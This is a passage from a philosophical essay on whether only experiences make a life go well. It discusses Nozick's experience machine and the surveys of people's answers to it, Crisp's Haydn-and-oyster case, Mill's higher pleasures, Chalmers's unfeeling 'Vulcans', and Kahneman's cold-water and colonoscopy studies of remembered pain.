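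However, some desires about one's own life also depend on distant facts. The father who wants his estranged daughter to prosper may also want to have raised her well enough to manage without him. If she is managing well on the other side of the world, he has what he wants, even if he dies believing that he failed her. The restricted theory implies that this made his life better, while objective subjectivists think it did him no good.

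The theories can also disagree when people want something because they are misinformed. Suppose a woman with a headache wants to take a tablet that, unknown to her, will make it worse. If her actual desires determine what is good for her, taking the tablet is good for her in at least one respect. Many preference theorists would avoid this conclusion by counting only the desires she would have if she knew the facts. An objective subjectivist can say the tablet is bad for her because it will make her head hurt more, without asking what she would want.

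A desire shaped by hardship is harder to correct. Imagine a farm labourer who has worked fourteen hours a day since childhood and has stopped wanting rest because wanting it was pointless. She may have no false beliefs. If she is still exhausted and sore, an objective subjectivist can say that her life is going badly, while a simple preference theory has trouble saying so because she has everything she asks for. But suppose she has adapted so thoroughly that she no longer feels tired or sad, and her days feel as good to her as her employer's feel to him. The objective subjectivist must then say that her life is going as well as his, which is a problem for that view. A preference theorist who asks what she would want after trying an easier life may be able to say that she is missing something.

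People also sometimes want things that make them feel worse. During his last illness, Sigmund Freud refused pain medication because it dulled his thinking. Parfit says that if a life goes better when its experiences are the ones the person prefers, Freud's went better without the medication. A hedonist has to say that it went worse, unless thinking clearly gave him enough pleasure to outweigh the pain. But Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, points out that Freud put up with pain for the sake of thinking, which also goes on in the mind. An objective subjectivist who values other experiences besides pleasure might therefore approve of his choice, on the grounds that the experience of thinking clearly was worth the pain whether or not he preferred it.

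### A father's wish in numbers

Suppose that the father never hears from his daughter and has to guess how she is doing. If he believes that she is prospering, the rest of his life will contain 5 more units of happiness than of suffering. If he believes that she isn't, it will contain 5 more units of suffering than of happiness. He wants her to prosper, with a strength of 8, and he wants to feel content, with a strength of 3. A preference theorist adds the strength of each desire that comes true and subtracts the strength of each one that doesn't. (To keep things simple, the theory here counts his desire for her to prosper as a desire about his own life.)

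| | Experience | Preferences | Corrected preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prospers and he believes it | 5 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| She prospers but he believes she doesn't | −5 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 9 = −1 |
| She doesn't prosper but he believes she does | 5 | −8 + 3 = −5 | −8 + 9 = 1 |
| She doesn't prosper and he knows it in his bones | −5 | −8 − 3 = −11 | −8 − 9 = −17 |

The theories use different units, so only the order within each column matters. When the father is wrong about his daughter, a preference theorist thinks he is better off miserable with a thriving daughter than content with a struggling one, and an objective subjectivist thinks the reverse.

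The last column shows what might happen if we corrected his preferences. Perhaps he had underestimated how wretched years of worry would be, and with full information his desire to feel content would have a strength of 9. The preference theorist now agrees that he is better off happily mistaken than unhappily mistaken. But she still thinks that a contented father is much better off if his daughter really is prospering, by 17 to 1, while the objective subjectivist sees no difference. Telling the father how his daughter is doing wouldn't remove this disagreement, because it might change his beliefs and feelings but wouldn't give him a reason to stop caring about her.

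Correcting preferences settles disagreements that rest on ignorance, such as the one about the tablet. But preference theorists and objective subjectivists would still disagree about which things make a life better, unless fully informed people wanted nothing for its own sake except good experiences. In that case, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes, a preference theory would become indistinguishable from a theory on which only mental states matter. The two sides would then disagree only about whether good experiences are good because people want them.

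We have little reason to expect information to have this effect, since parents who learn more about worry don't usually stop caring how their children are. A theorist could declare that every other desire must contain some error, but she would then be judging what is worth wanting by something other than what people want.

### Sidgwick on truth and freedom

The father's desire is for his daughter to do well, not just for him to believe that she is. A century before Nozick, Sidgwick discussed similar desires in *The Methods of Ethics*. He noticed that people sometimes choose a painful truth over a comfortable fiction, or poverty and freedom over luxurious servitude. Others prefer virtue or the contemplation of beauty to more pleasant states of mind. One might conclude that some conscious states are better than more pleasant ones.

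Sidgwick replied that these people really prefer something other than a conscious state. The person who chooses truth wants a certain relation between her mind and something outside it. If she later discovered that what she took for the truth was false, he argued, she would think her preference had been mistaken. No later discovery could have made her choice less reasonable if she had only been choosing between two states of consciousness. Similarly, someone who chose freedom would regard his choice as a mistake if he became convinced that everyone is a slave of circumstances.

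Sidgwick held that, apart from its truth and the feelings that accompany it, a thought has nothing desirable or undesirable in it. This counts against the pluralist version of objective subjectivism, on which the experience of understanding something is good in itself. But his reply also helps Nozick. The machine can make people feel that they know things and are free, but it can't supply the relations to reality that Sidgwick thought they wanted.

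Sidgwick saw that someone could define "conscious life" broadly enough to include these relations, and then count truth, freedom, virtue and beauty as goods alongside happiness. Sumner (1992) explains in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* that Sidgwick went on to argue for happiness instead. Sidgwick's account of what people want can't settle the matter by itself, because people can want things that do them no good. Objective subjectivists still need to explain why so many people think that contact with reality makes a life better. People's answers to cases like Nozick's may have little to do with the value of reality.

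### Asking people about the machine

Someone might refuse the machine because she fears that it will break down, because she would lose her family, or because she would rather leave things as they are. Psychologists call this last preference status quo bias when it is irrational. To test whether it explains people's answers, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's case. He asked students to imagine that someone tells them their whole life has been a simulation and offers to unplug them. In one version their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and in another they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

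Reversing the case doesn't remove the bias, since the machine then becomes the status quo. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to avoid this bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Weijers told first-year students to assume that the machine worked perfectly and to ignore the effects on other people. He then asked, "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself in this situation?"

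In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Cosker-Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers offered American online workers a permanent place in a machine that was much more enjoyable than normal life. He told some of them that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of contact. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers a shorter question, "would you enter?", in their 2020 survey, described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). The answers are in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

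| Survey | Who answered | The choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Brigard | 24 students | Stay in the machine or leave for prison | 87% |
| de Brigard | 24 students | Stay in the machine or leave for Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | 79 students | Nozick's original case | 16% |
| Weijers (2013) | 77 students | Boris, much happier in the machine | 55% |
| Cosker-Rowland | 81 online workers | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
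| Weijers (2018) | 140 online workers | A permanent place in a machine | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | 101 online workers | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 68% |
| PhilPapers | 1,642 philosophers | Enter or not | 13% |

Seventy-seven per cent of the philosophers said they wouldn't enter. But the question didn't ask whether entering would be best for them, so a philosopher could refuse for her children's sake and still be a hedonist. The PhilPapers editors wondered in *Editors' thoughts* whether they should have asked if entering is rational.

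A few other studies make the evidence less clear. When de Brigard told students only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith asked a more varied group a similar question and 71 per cent chose to stay, though he put more emphasis on having to start life again. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent would enter a machine but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill leaves people's perception of the world intact, so it doesn't really test whether they value reality.

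### How much does status quo bias explain?

The students' answers about Nozick's original case differed from their answers about Boris by about 40 percentage points. Weijers also tested versions in between. Removing various distractions from the story changed the answers by 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself by 12, and making neither choice the status quo by another 12. Asking about a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, since nobody has to imagine giving up their own life. On these figures, the bias accounts for between 12 and 24 of the 40 points, which leaves 16 to 28 for other explanations.

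Some people who refuse Nozick's machine don't accept the story as told. About a third of the students who refused it rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine wouldn't work. Guido Löhr found that, among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of other people rejected part of the story or added something to it. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to status quo bias as an explanation of the refusals.

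Losing touch with loved ones also seems to matter a great deal, since the figure rose from 42 to 68 per cent when they had already gone. People may value real relationships and see less point in staying in reality without them. But a hedonist would also expect this rise, because life outside would be lonelier and less pleasant.

Even if biases explained every refusal, that would only remove one piece of evidence against the view that experience is all that matters, not show that the view is true. Hawkins observes that de Brigard's results show at most that people don't think a life in the machine is terrible. Nozick needs to claim only that it isn't the *best* life, and someone who values both pleasure and reality can easily prefer a simulation to prison. Cosker-Rowland makes the same point about the 55 per cent who chose the machine for Boris, since they could value reality too and still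 choose it because he would be so much happier there.

The version in which Boris is equally happy either way is a better test, because an objective subjectivist should think that neither life would be better for him. Of the 81 people asked, 73 chose reality. The survey didn't let them answer that it made no difference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious mistake. Cosker-Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said anything like this when explaining the choice, and that indifferent people would have split about evenly. But they might not have split evenly, since someone who thought the two lives equally good for Boris might still pick the real one because it seemed more admirable. Most people explained that reality matters in itself, which isn't quite the same as saying that it matters *for Boris*.

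### Twins with the same experiences

Hawkins prefers not to ask people whether they would enter the machine. She admits that she would refuse because she wants to know what happens to the people she loves, and that she would want this whether or not it was good for her. She instead adapts an example of Roger Crisp's and imagines twins, Molly and Polly. Molly has a wonderful life and dies at 100. Scientists put Polly in a machine at birth and give her exactly the same experiences, moment by moment, for 100 years. Neither twin has to give anything up, and the machine never fails.

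Many people will still think Molly had the better life. One reason might be that she got what she wanted, such as a visit to Japan, while Polly only seemed to. But as Hawkins explains, they needn't be preference theorists. They might instead think Molly's life was better because she knew the truth about it, while Polly didn't know the truth about hers. These reasons can conflict. If true belief is what matters, the father is better off correctly believing that his daughter is struggling than wrongly believing that she isn't, whatever he wants.

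However, the intuition about the twins seems weaker than the one about Nozick's original case. Bramble feels strongly that entering the machine wouldn't be best for someone, but finds it much more plausible that Molly and Polly are equally well off. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that moral judgements distort such comparisons, because the person in the real world does some good for others. An objective subjectivist can agree that Molly's life was more admirable, and better for her friends and patients, without thinking that it was better for Molly.

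She could also try to explain the intuition away. Matthew Silverstein argues that people acquire a desire for contact with reality because having it tends to make them happy, and that their intuitions about welfare reflect this desire. Crisp suggests that early humans who cared about honesty and accomplishment were more likely to survive and prosper. Bramble asks which intuitions about welfare would be left if we dismissed every one that can be explained this way. This is a fair question for objective subjectivists, who have to protect the belief that pain is bad from the same kind of argument.

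### Theories that fit both cases

Another difficulty for objective subjectivists is that some theories can accommodate both Nozick's machine and Parfit's stranger. On Sumner's theory, as Hawkins describes it, a life can't go well without happiness, but happiness isn't enough. A happy person is worse off than she thinks if her happiness depends on false information or on values that aren't authentically her own, but she can never be better off than she thinks. So Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery, and Polly's life is worse than it feels. Sumner can also say that the contented labourer is worse off than she feels if hardship has given her values that aren't really hers.

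Hawkins mentions, but doesn't defend, the view that facts about a person's life can be good for her in themselves, but only if she knows about them. This view also implies that the recovery does nothing for Parfit and that Molly is better off than Polly. Fred Feldman has proposed a form of hedonism that gives extra weight to pleasures taken in things that are true. It would explain what is wrong with the machine, but it does so by making the value of a pleasure depend on something other than the experience itself.

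Parfit's stranger therefore gives objective subjectivists an advantage over simple preference theories but not over these rivals, which also require experience for a good life. The objective subjectivists' best reply may be to ask why unknown facts can harm people but not benefit them. If the stranger's recovery can't improve Parfit's life because it never affects his experience, it seems odd that Polly's life should be worse because her trip to Japan wasn't real. Sumner could answer that Polly is happy *about* a trip that never took place, whereas the recovery has nothing to do with any happiness of Parfit's. That difference is real, but someone who doubts that the truth of a happy belief matters to the person who holds it will still ask why being happy about an unreal trip makes Polly worse off.

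## The contented oyster and the unfeeling thinker: is pleasantness all that makes an experience good?

If Molly and Polly, the twins with identical experiences, had equally good lives, then the value of their lives lay in their experiences. But that doesn't tell us what made those experiences good. Hedonists say the twins' hundred years were good exactly to the extent that they were pleasant. Other objective subjectivists think that other qualities of the experiences also mattered, such as insight or tenderness. To choose between these views, it helps to imagine a life with pleasure and very little else, and then a life with many other experiences but no pleasure.

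Roger Crisp described a life of the first kind in his 1997 book on John Stuart Mill, in a passage that BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reprints. You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on earth, and an angel offers you a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be successful, cheerful and popular, travel, enjoy field sports and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild sensual pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's as long as you like.

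### How long the oyster needs

Suppose Haydn's life contains an average of 1,000 units of pleasure a year, after subtracting his pains, and the oyster's contains 1. Over 77 years, Haydn's total is 77,000 units, so the oyster overtakes him after 77,000 years. Making the oyster's pleasure fainter only delays this. If Haydn's total is *H* and the oyster gets *e* a year, the oyster catches up after *H*/*e* years, which is finite if *H* is finite and *e* is above zero. A hedonist who adds up pleasure must therefore advise you to choose the oyster's life if it is long enough.

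The calculation assumes that Haydn's pleasures and the oyster's lie on one scale, that a pleasure is worth as much the thousandth time as the first, and that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. Hedonists who want to maintain that Haydn's life is better have to reject at least one of these assumptions.

Crisp rejects the single scale. He thinks Haydn's life can contain more enjoyment than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives. To support this, he imagines a woman who has just drunk a cool glass of lemonade and finished *Pride and Prejudice* for the first time. She might say that she would never enjoy drinking lemonade as much as she enjoyed the novel, no matter how long she kept drinking.

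Heathwood, in a review of Crisp's *Reasons and the Good*, finds this almost inconceivable. He thinks it is worth exploring whether *value* behaves this way, though he is inclined to doubt it. Enjoyment, however, is a psychological quantity, and Crisp's view seems to imply that Heathwood will get more of it from the next Mark Twain quotation he hears than everyone in history will ever get from great meals, massages and heroin. Heathwood suggests that the woman really means that the novel was better or more important to her. If so, her judgement counts against hedonism, because she thinks a smaller amount of enjoyment can be worth more than a larger one.

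Ben Bramble, a hedonist, denies that repeating a pleasure always adds value to a life. He holds that a pleasure adds nothing unless it introduces something qualitatively new, so the oyster's later years are worth nothing. He compares pleasure to colourfulness, since a miniature of a Jackson Pollock can be more colourful than an enormous Rothko in one or two drab colours. Van der Deijl defends the experience requirement but doesn't think pleasure is all that matters in experience. He replies that a meal of many dishes that taste merely fine may be better than a plate of one's favourite food, but it isn't more pleasurable. If only pleasure matters, it is hard to see why the second of two equally pleasant moments should count for less.

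Heathwood points out that Crisp's example combines two complaints, since the oyster's pleasures are both low and monotonous. We could imagine someone enjoying the same witty line of Jane Austen's for millennia. That pleasure isn't low, but few people would prefer such a life to Haydn's. We could also imagine an oyster that enjoyed a slightly different warm current every day. On Bramble's theory, each new pleasure would add value to the oyster's life, but that life would still look poor.

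A hedonist could recommend the oyster's life. Nobody can really imagine 77,000 years, and we may be picturing our own boredom inside the shell, though the oyster is never bored. Fred Feldman's example of a man called Porky avoids the long timescale. Porky spends all his time in a pigsty, engaged in obscene sexual activities that he finds highly pleasurable. Most people don't think his life is going very well, but disgust may be influencing their judgment, as it may with Moore's heap of filth.

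### Mill's higher pleasures

The complaint that hedonism is a philosophy fit for swine is much older than the oyster example. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, names it and the experience machine as the two main objections behind hedonism's decline. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the people to judge between two pleasures are those who know both well. As Gibbs (1986) explains, Mill thought that if nearly all of these people decidedly prefer one pleasure, it is the more desirable, and that if they prefer it to *any* quantity of the other, its superior quality makes quantity "in comparison, of small account".

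The meaning of "quality" is unclear here. If composing a symphony is a higher pleasure because it is more pleasant, then higher quality is just a greater quantity of pleasantness, and a long enough oyster life can contain as much. If it is a higher pleasure for some other reason, then something besides pleasantness makes experiences better, and hedonism seems false. Moore used this argument against Mill in *Principia Ethica*. Crisp, himself a hedonist, has a similar worry. If an experience can be more valuable because it is noble, he doesn't see why nobility isn't good in its own right, or why an experience couldn't be noble without being enjoyable.

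Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, defends Mill by comparing pleasure to wine, which has separate properties of quality and quantity that a drinker can trade off against each other. Saunders argues that Mill can say the same about pleasure and remain a hedonist, without claiming that higher pleasures outrank any quantity of lower ones. Van der Deijl agrees that a hedonist can consistently say that only pleasures are good and that their quality counts, but he asks how a hedonist could decide which pleasures have high quality. The natural explanation of what is wrong with Porky's pleasures is that he lacks compassion and respect, which aren't amounts of pleasure.

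If quality of pleasure can be traded against quantity, a contented oyster that lives long enough has a better life than a human, unless the value of quantity has some limit. Similarly, if a good bottle of wine is worth fifty bad ones, fifty-one bad ones are worth more than the good one.

Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness*, defends hedonism differently. He conjectures that intellectual and bodily pleasures have different neutral points. A bad poem is barely unpleasant, while a good one can exalt us. We are therefore willing to read fifty poems that do nothing for us to find one that does, but nobody would eat fifty rotten strawberries to get one delicious one. This may show that the pleasure of a good poem is further above neutral than its intensity suggests. But that distance is still finite, so an oyster that lived long enough would still have more pleasure in total than Haydn.

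### Good experiences that aren't pleasures

An objective subjectivist can agree that quality is something other than pleasantness, because she need not hold that only pleasantness makes experiences good. But she has to explain what makes Haydn's life better in terms of what it was like to be him, such as how it felt to hear a theme resolve or to be fond of his friends. Kriegel calls this kind of view "list-experientialism". Every item on the list is an experience, and it is on the list because of what it is like, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys it. This is the pluralist version of objective subjectivism, applied to wellbeing. Richard Kraut's *The Quality of Life* (2018) defends a related position. According to Theunissen, Kraut argues that conscious experience is the only kind of thing that is intrinsically good for human beings.

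Hedonists might reply that all these experiences are pleasures in a broad sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) describes an inclusive use of the word that covers all joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment, which would include much of what Haydn has and the oyster lacks. But people also value some experiences they don't enjoy. Aaron Smuts describes watching an episode of Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage* in which a husband tells his wife he is leaving with his lover, and she begs to see a picture of the other woman. While watching, Smuts wanted to be having the experience, but he wouldn't call it pleasurable in any way.

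We could call any valuable experience a pleasure, even if it doesn't feel pleasant. Van der Deijl objects that "only pleasure makes experiences good" would then be true by definition. We would also lose a useful way of describing people's choices, since an artist who suffers for the sake of beauty would only be exchanging one pleasure for another.

Rawlette takes a position in between. According to a listener's summary of her interview on Gus's *Utilitarian Podcast*, she thinks that good experiences differ in character as well as intensity, so love, laughter and understanding need not be different amounts of the same feeling, a view the listener calls "pluralistic hedonism". But she still holds that all good experiences feel good, so an insight that didn't feel good at all would have no value in itself.

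Pluralism alone doesn't solve the oyster problem. If Haydn's insights and affections add an amount *G* to his life, his total is *H* + *G*, which is still finite, so the oyster will overtake him a little later. Van der Deijl avoids this by limiting how much pleasure alone can add to well-being. He proposes that the balance of pleasure over pain determines how well off someone is up to a certain level. Above that level, other experiential goods, such as novelty, self-understanding, compassion and the experience of beauty, matter more and more, as long as the experience is at least slightly pleasant. If the level is 50,000 units, the oyster reaches it after 50,000 years and never gets any further. Haydn's pleasures take him to the same level, and the rest of his experience takes him beyond it.

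Van der Deijl objects that hedonists can't explain why a pleasure should be worth less to someone who has already had a lot of it. His own theory also needs to explain why there should be such a limit, and he leaves open what makes the other items on his list good. He mentions people with Alzheimer's disease who seem stuck in joyful emotions. They may feel plenty of pleasure, but they have lost the ability to connect and understand their experiences, an ability the oyster never had. This is a good reason to think the oyster's life is missing something, but not to think that another thousand years of contentment would add nothing to it.

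The requirement that the experience be slightly pleasant is also a problem. Van der Deijl includes it because Antti Kauppinen objected that a new experience doesn't clearly benefit someone who doesn't enjoy it at all. But if Smuts is right that he took no pleasure in Bergman's episode, the requirement implies that its beauty didn't benefit him. A pluralist who wants to count Smuts's evening as good has to accept that an experience can be good without being pleasant.

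### A conscious being without pleasure or pain

In his book *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines a "Vulcan", named after the species in *Star Trek*: a conscious creature that never feels happiness, suffering, pleasure, pain or anything else positive or negative. (Artemis, Mogensen's emotionless alien or robot, would be a Vulcan if she were conscious.) Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, and wrong to kill a whole planet of them to save one human with ordinary feelings. He concludes that every conscious being has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake.

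In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies warns that it is easy to imagine a Vulcan wrongly. Spock is a poor example because he still has some feelings. Taking away bodily pleasures isn't enough either, because people are also pleased *about* things. Smithies adapts Feldman's example of an injured motorcyclist who is too heavily anaesthetised to feel any sensations but is pleased to have survived. A Vulcan couldn't be pleased about that. It also couldn't feel desires or emotions, since Smithies thinks these always involve pleasure or displeasure.

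He also doubts that our reactions to killing Vulcans show that they have moral status. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to shorten one's commute, even though nothing is good or bad for either. Rainforests and paintings may matter only because of their effects on others, and the same may be true of Vulcans.

Smithies then describes the Blob, a creature that drifts along the bottom of the ocean and has a few sensations and thoughts, such as "That is red". It doesn't care whether there are red things nearby, or whether it survives. It is a Vulcan by Chalmers's definition, but Smithies can't see how anything could make its life go better or worse for it.

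He also builds on a case of Andrew Lee's to argue against the claim that simply being conscious is good for a creature. Suppose being conscious always adds some amount *c* to the value of a life, while a pain subtracts *d*. Now imagine a creature whose only experience is one pain, mild enough that *d* is smaller than *c*. Being conscious would then be good for it overall, which seems implausible.

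A pluralist can accept all this and still value unenjoyed insight. Kriegel distinguishes whether consciousness as such has value from whether some kinds of it do. If fish and birds were valuable but other animals weren't, being an animal wouldn't be valuable as such. The pluralist can likewise say that insight is good and that seeing a red patch isn't. A harder question for the pluralist is whether a Vulcan mathematician who suddenly sees why a theorem has to be true, but feels no delight, has a better life than the Blob.

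Smithies's argument implies that nothing can be good or bad for the unfeeling mathematician. It rests on what he calls the Resonance Constraint, an idea he takes from Peter Railton, who wrote that whatever is good for a person must connect with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. In Smithies's version, nothing can be good or bad for a being unless that being has desires or other favourable attitudes that give it reasons to act. He holds that an attitude can give such reasons only by disposing the being to feel pleasure or displeasure, and the mathematician has no such disposition.

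Hedonists can easily accept this constraint, because they think pleasure is what makes a life good. Pluralists who think the mathematician's insight is good for her must reject it. They have some grounds to, because they already deny that an experience needs anyone's approval to be good. Still, it would be strange to congratulate the mathematician on how well her life was going when nothing in it mattered to her.

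Smithies also thinks we need the constraint to explain why zombies can't be well or badly off. He recognizes a simpler explanation, that only experiences are good for anyone, but rejects it because of Nozick's experience machine. An objective subjectivist already rejects Nozick's argument, so she can use the simpler explanation, which leaves open whether a Vulcan's insight is good.

She could also say that the insight is good, period, without being good *for* the mathematician. Smithies allows that consciousness might have value of this kind, as he thinks unconscious life does. But he also agrees with Moore that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see it. If a Vulcan's insight can be good without being good for anyone, an objective subjectivist can't dismiss the value of Moore's beautiful world just because it benefits nobody.

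In *Consciousness Is Sublime*, Niikawa (2025) thinks that consciousness has aesthetic value whether or not it is pleasant. He sometimes feels awe when he attends to how mysterious, complex and important for wellbeing consciousness is. He compares this to the awe he felt when he saw volcanoes and glaciers together in Iceland. He argues that feeling awe at something gives a person some reason to believe it is sublime, just as fear of a wasp gives her some reason to believe it is dangerous.

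Niikawa considers the objection that most people don't feel this awe. If he admired chewing gum stuck to a pavement, other people's disgust would be evidence that he was wrong. But he thinks most people asked to judge consciousness aesthetically would be puzzled, partly because they haven't learned to attend to it in the right way. He concludes that consciousness is sublime and that this gives us a reason not to kill a conscious being that feels neither pleasure nor pain.

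This is the same kind of reason we have not to destroy a glacier, and it doesn't show that the Vulcan's life is good for her. It is also awkward for an objective subjectivist, who has to say that a glacier's sublimity is valuable only because of people's experiences of it. Someone could say the same about the sublimity of a Vulcan's mind. Kriegel's view gives Vulcans more protection, because he thinks every conscious creature has dignity, so we ought to treat it as an end in itself and not merely as a means. But a creature could have dignity even if none of its experiences were good.

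### What belongs on the list?

A pluralist has to explain why insight is on her list and seeing a red patch isn't. An early draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003) distinguishes a list of good things from an account of what makes them good. Someone who lists accomplishment, for example, might say it is good because it perfects human nature, because people desire it, or simply because it is accomplishment. An objective subjectivist can't appeal to desire, and perfecting human nature involves more than how an experience feels. She therefore has to say that each experience on her list, such as insight or tenderness, is good because of what that experience is like.

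This sounds arbitrary, but hedonists also have to stop explaining somewhere. They say pleasant experiences are good because they are pleasant, which amounts to a list with one item. But hedonists like Rawlette and Sinhababu can at least claim to find the goodness of pleasure by introspection. If the pluralist says insight also feels good, in its own way, she has adopted something like Rawlette's view and can no longer count the Vulcan's insight as valuable. If she says it needn't feel good, she has to rely on intuitions about which experiences are valuable. Objective list theorists have equally strong intuitions about real friendship and knowledge, and she will find it hard to explain why hers deserve more trust.

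The items are also difficult to compare. If a moment of insight is worth some fixed amount of pleasure, enough mild pleasure will outweigh any number of insights. If any insight is worth more than any amount of pleasure, a brief insight would be worth years of lost happiness. Van der Deijl's proposal avoids the second result by making pleasure and pain decisive when a life is going badly. Kriegel thinks that some comparisons have no answer, because epistemic value, which belongs to things like truth and understanding, can't be measured against ethical value. If the value of insight is epistemic, there may be no fact about whether an insight is better than a pleasure, and so no single ranking of experiences.

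The mathematician's proof might also contain a mistake she never notices. If her moment of insight feels exactly like a real one, an objective subjectivist has to say it is just as good. This is harder to accept for insight than for pleasure, because people who value understanding usually want to get things right. Kriegel discusses David Bourget's argument that grasping a claim, unlike merely believing it, involves a conscious experience. This would make experience part of what is valuable in understanding. But the pluralist needs the experience to be just as valuable when there is nothing true to understand.

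Novelty raises a further problem, because whether an experience is new depends on what came before it. If *feeling* new is what matters, the angel could improve the oyster's life by erasing its memory every night, so that each day's bath felt like the first. The angel could also add a daily feeling of profound insight, and most of us would still ask for Haydn's life. If actually *being* new is what matters, two experiences could feel exactly the same but differ in value, so the value of an experience wouldn't depend only on its own nature.

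A pluralist could answer that novelty makes a whole series of experiences better, not any single one. The series still consists entirely of experiences, and its variety is intrinsic to it. This answer would also give her a reason to limit the value of the oyster's life, since a million identical days might make a poor series however pleasant each day was. But she would have to give up the idea that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments, and find another way to work out how good or bad a stretch of experience is.

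## The longer, milder ending: which of two painful episodes was worse?

Anyone who thinks that only experiences matter needs a way to work out how good or bad a whole stretch of time is from how good or bad each moment is. Nobody could check the answer for a life as long as the oyster's, but psychologists have studied the same problem using pains that last about a minute. They have found that many people who have been through two painful episodes choose to repeat the one that contained more pain.

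### Sixty seconds or ninety

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues paid 32 male students to put their hands in cold water. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in moderately painful 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with his other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenter, without telling him, let the water warm to about 15 °C. Some students did the long trial first and others did it second. They were expecting a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one.

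The students also turned a knob to rate their discomfort from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average reading was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, so the first minute apparently felt much the same in both. Over the last 30 seconds of the long trial, the average fell by 2.65 points, but the water was still distinctly unpleasant. Of the 21 students whose readings fell by at least two points, 17 chose to repeat the long trial. The other 11 reported little or no improvement, and 6 of them chose the short trial. When the researchers ran the experiment again without the knob, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

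Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, rule out several good reasons the students might have had for their choice. All of them took their hands out as soon as they could, so they weren't trying to prove how much they could take. None described the last 30 seconds as pleasant. The relief was also stronger after the short trial, which should have counted in its favour. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer, and one muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Yet on average they said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more.

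In the original paper, Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They think the students picked the trial whose memory they disliked less. They doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have turned it down to keep his hand in slowly warming water.

People make similar choices about other unpleasant experiences. Schreiber and Kahneman played pairs of sounds, such as ten seconds of an unpleasant noise at 78 decibels and the same noise followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. Listeners tended to prefer hearing the longer one again. Shadmehr (2013) describes a related result for physical effort, in which people preferred a force that ended gradually to one that ended quickly, even though this meant exerting force for longer.

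### Two studies in hospitals

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel, and 133 having lithotripsy, in which shock waves break up kidney stones. The patients reported their pain during the procedure and later judged how much there had been in total. Their judgements depended heavily on how bad the pain was at its worst and in the last three minutes. Patients didn't remember long procedures as especially bad.

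The colonoscopies lasted anywhere from 4 to 69 minutes, so duration had plenty of room to matter. Kahneman and colleagues report in *Back to Bentham?* that the patients' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their pain at its worst and at the end, but only 0.03 with duration. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one measure predicted the other perfectly, and 0 that it didn't help.) Most people who look at the paper's pain records for two patients think that Patient B had a worse time than Patient A. But A was in much more pain than B at the end, and A remembered the procedure as worse.

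Such patients differ in many ways besides how their procedures end. To isolate the effect of the ending, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or an extended one. In the extended version, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but usually less painful than what came before. Nobody told the patients which version they were getting. On a scale from 0 to 10, pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 in the extended group and 2.5 in the ordinary group. Afterwards, the extended group rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, and the ordinary group at 4.9. About nine in ten patients had received a painkiller or sedative, which might have affected their memories, but adjusting for this made no difference.

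The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending leaves a better memory, but weaker evidence that people remember *more* pain as less. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the extended group (3.5 × 27.6 minutes) and 99 for the ordinary group (3.7 × 26.8 minutes). These products should be close to the average totals, because pain and duration were almost uncorrelated. So the extended group probably didn't suffer more in total. They happened to have slightly less pain earlier on, which made up for the extra minute. The cold-water experiment is better evidence that people remember more pain as less, because every student went through both trials.

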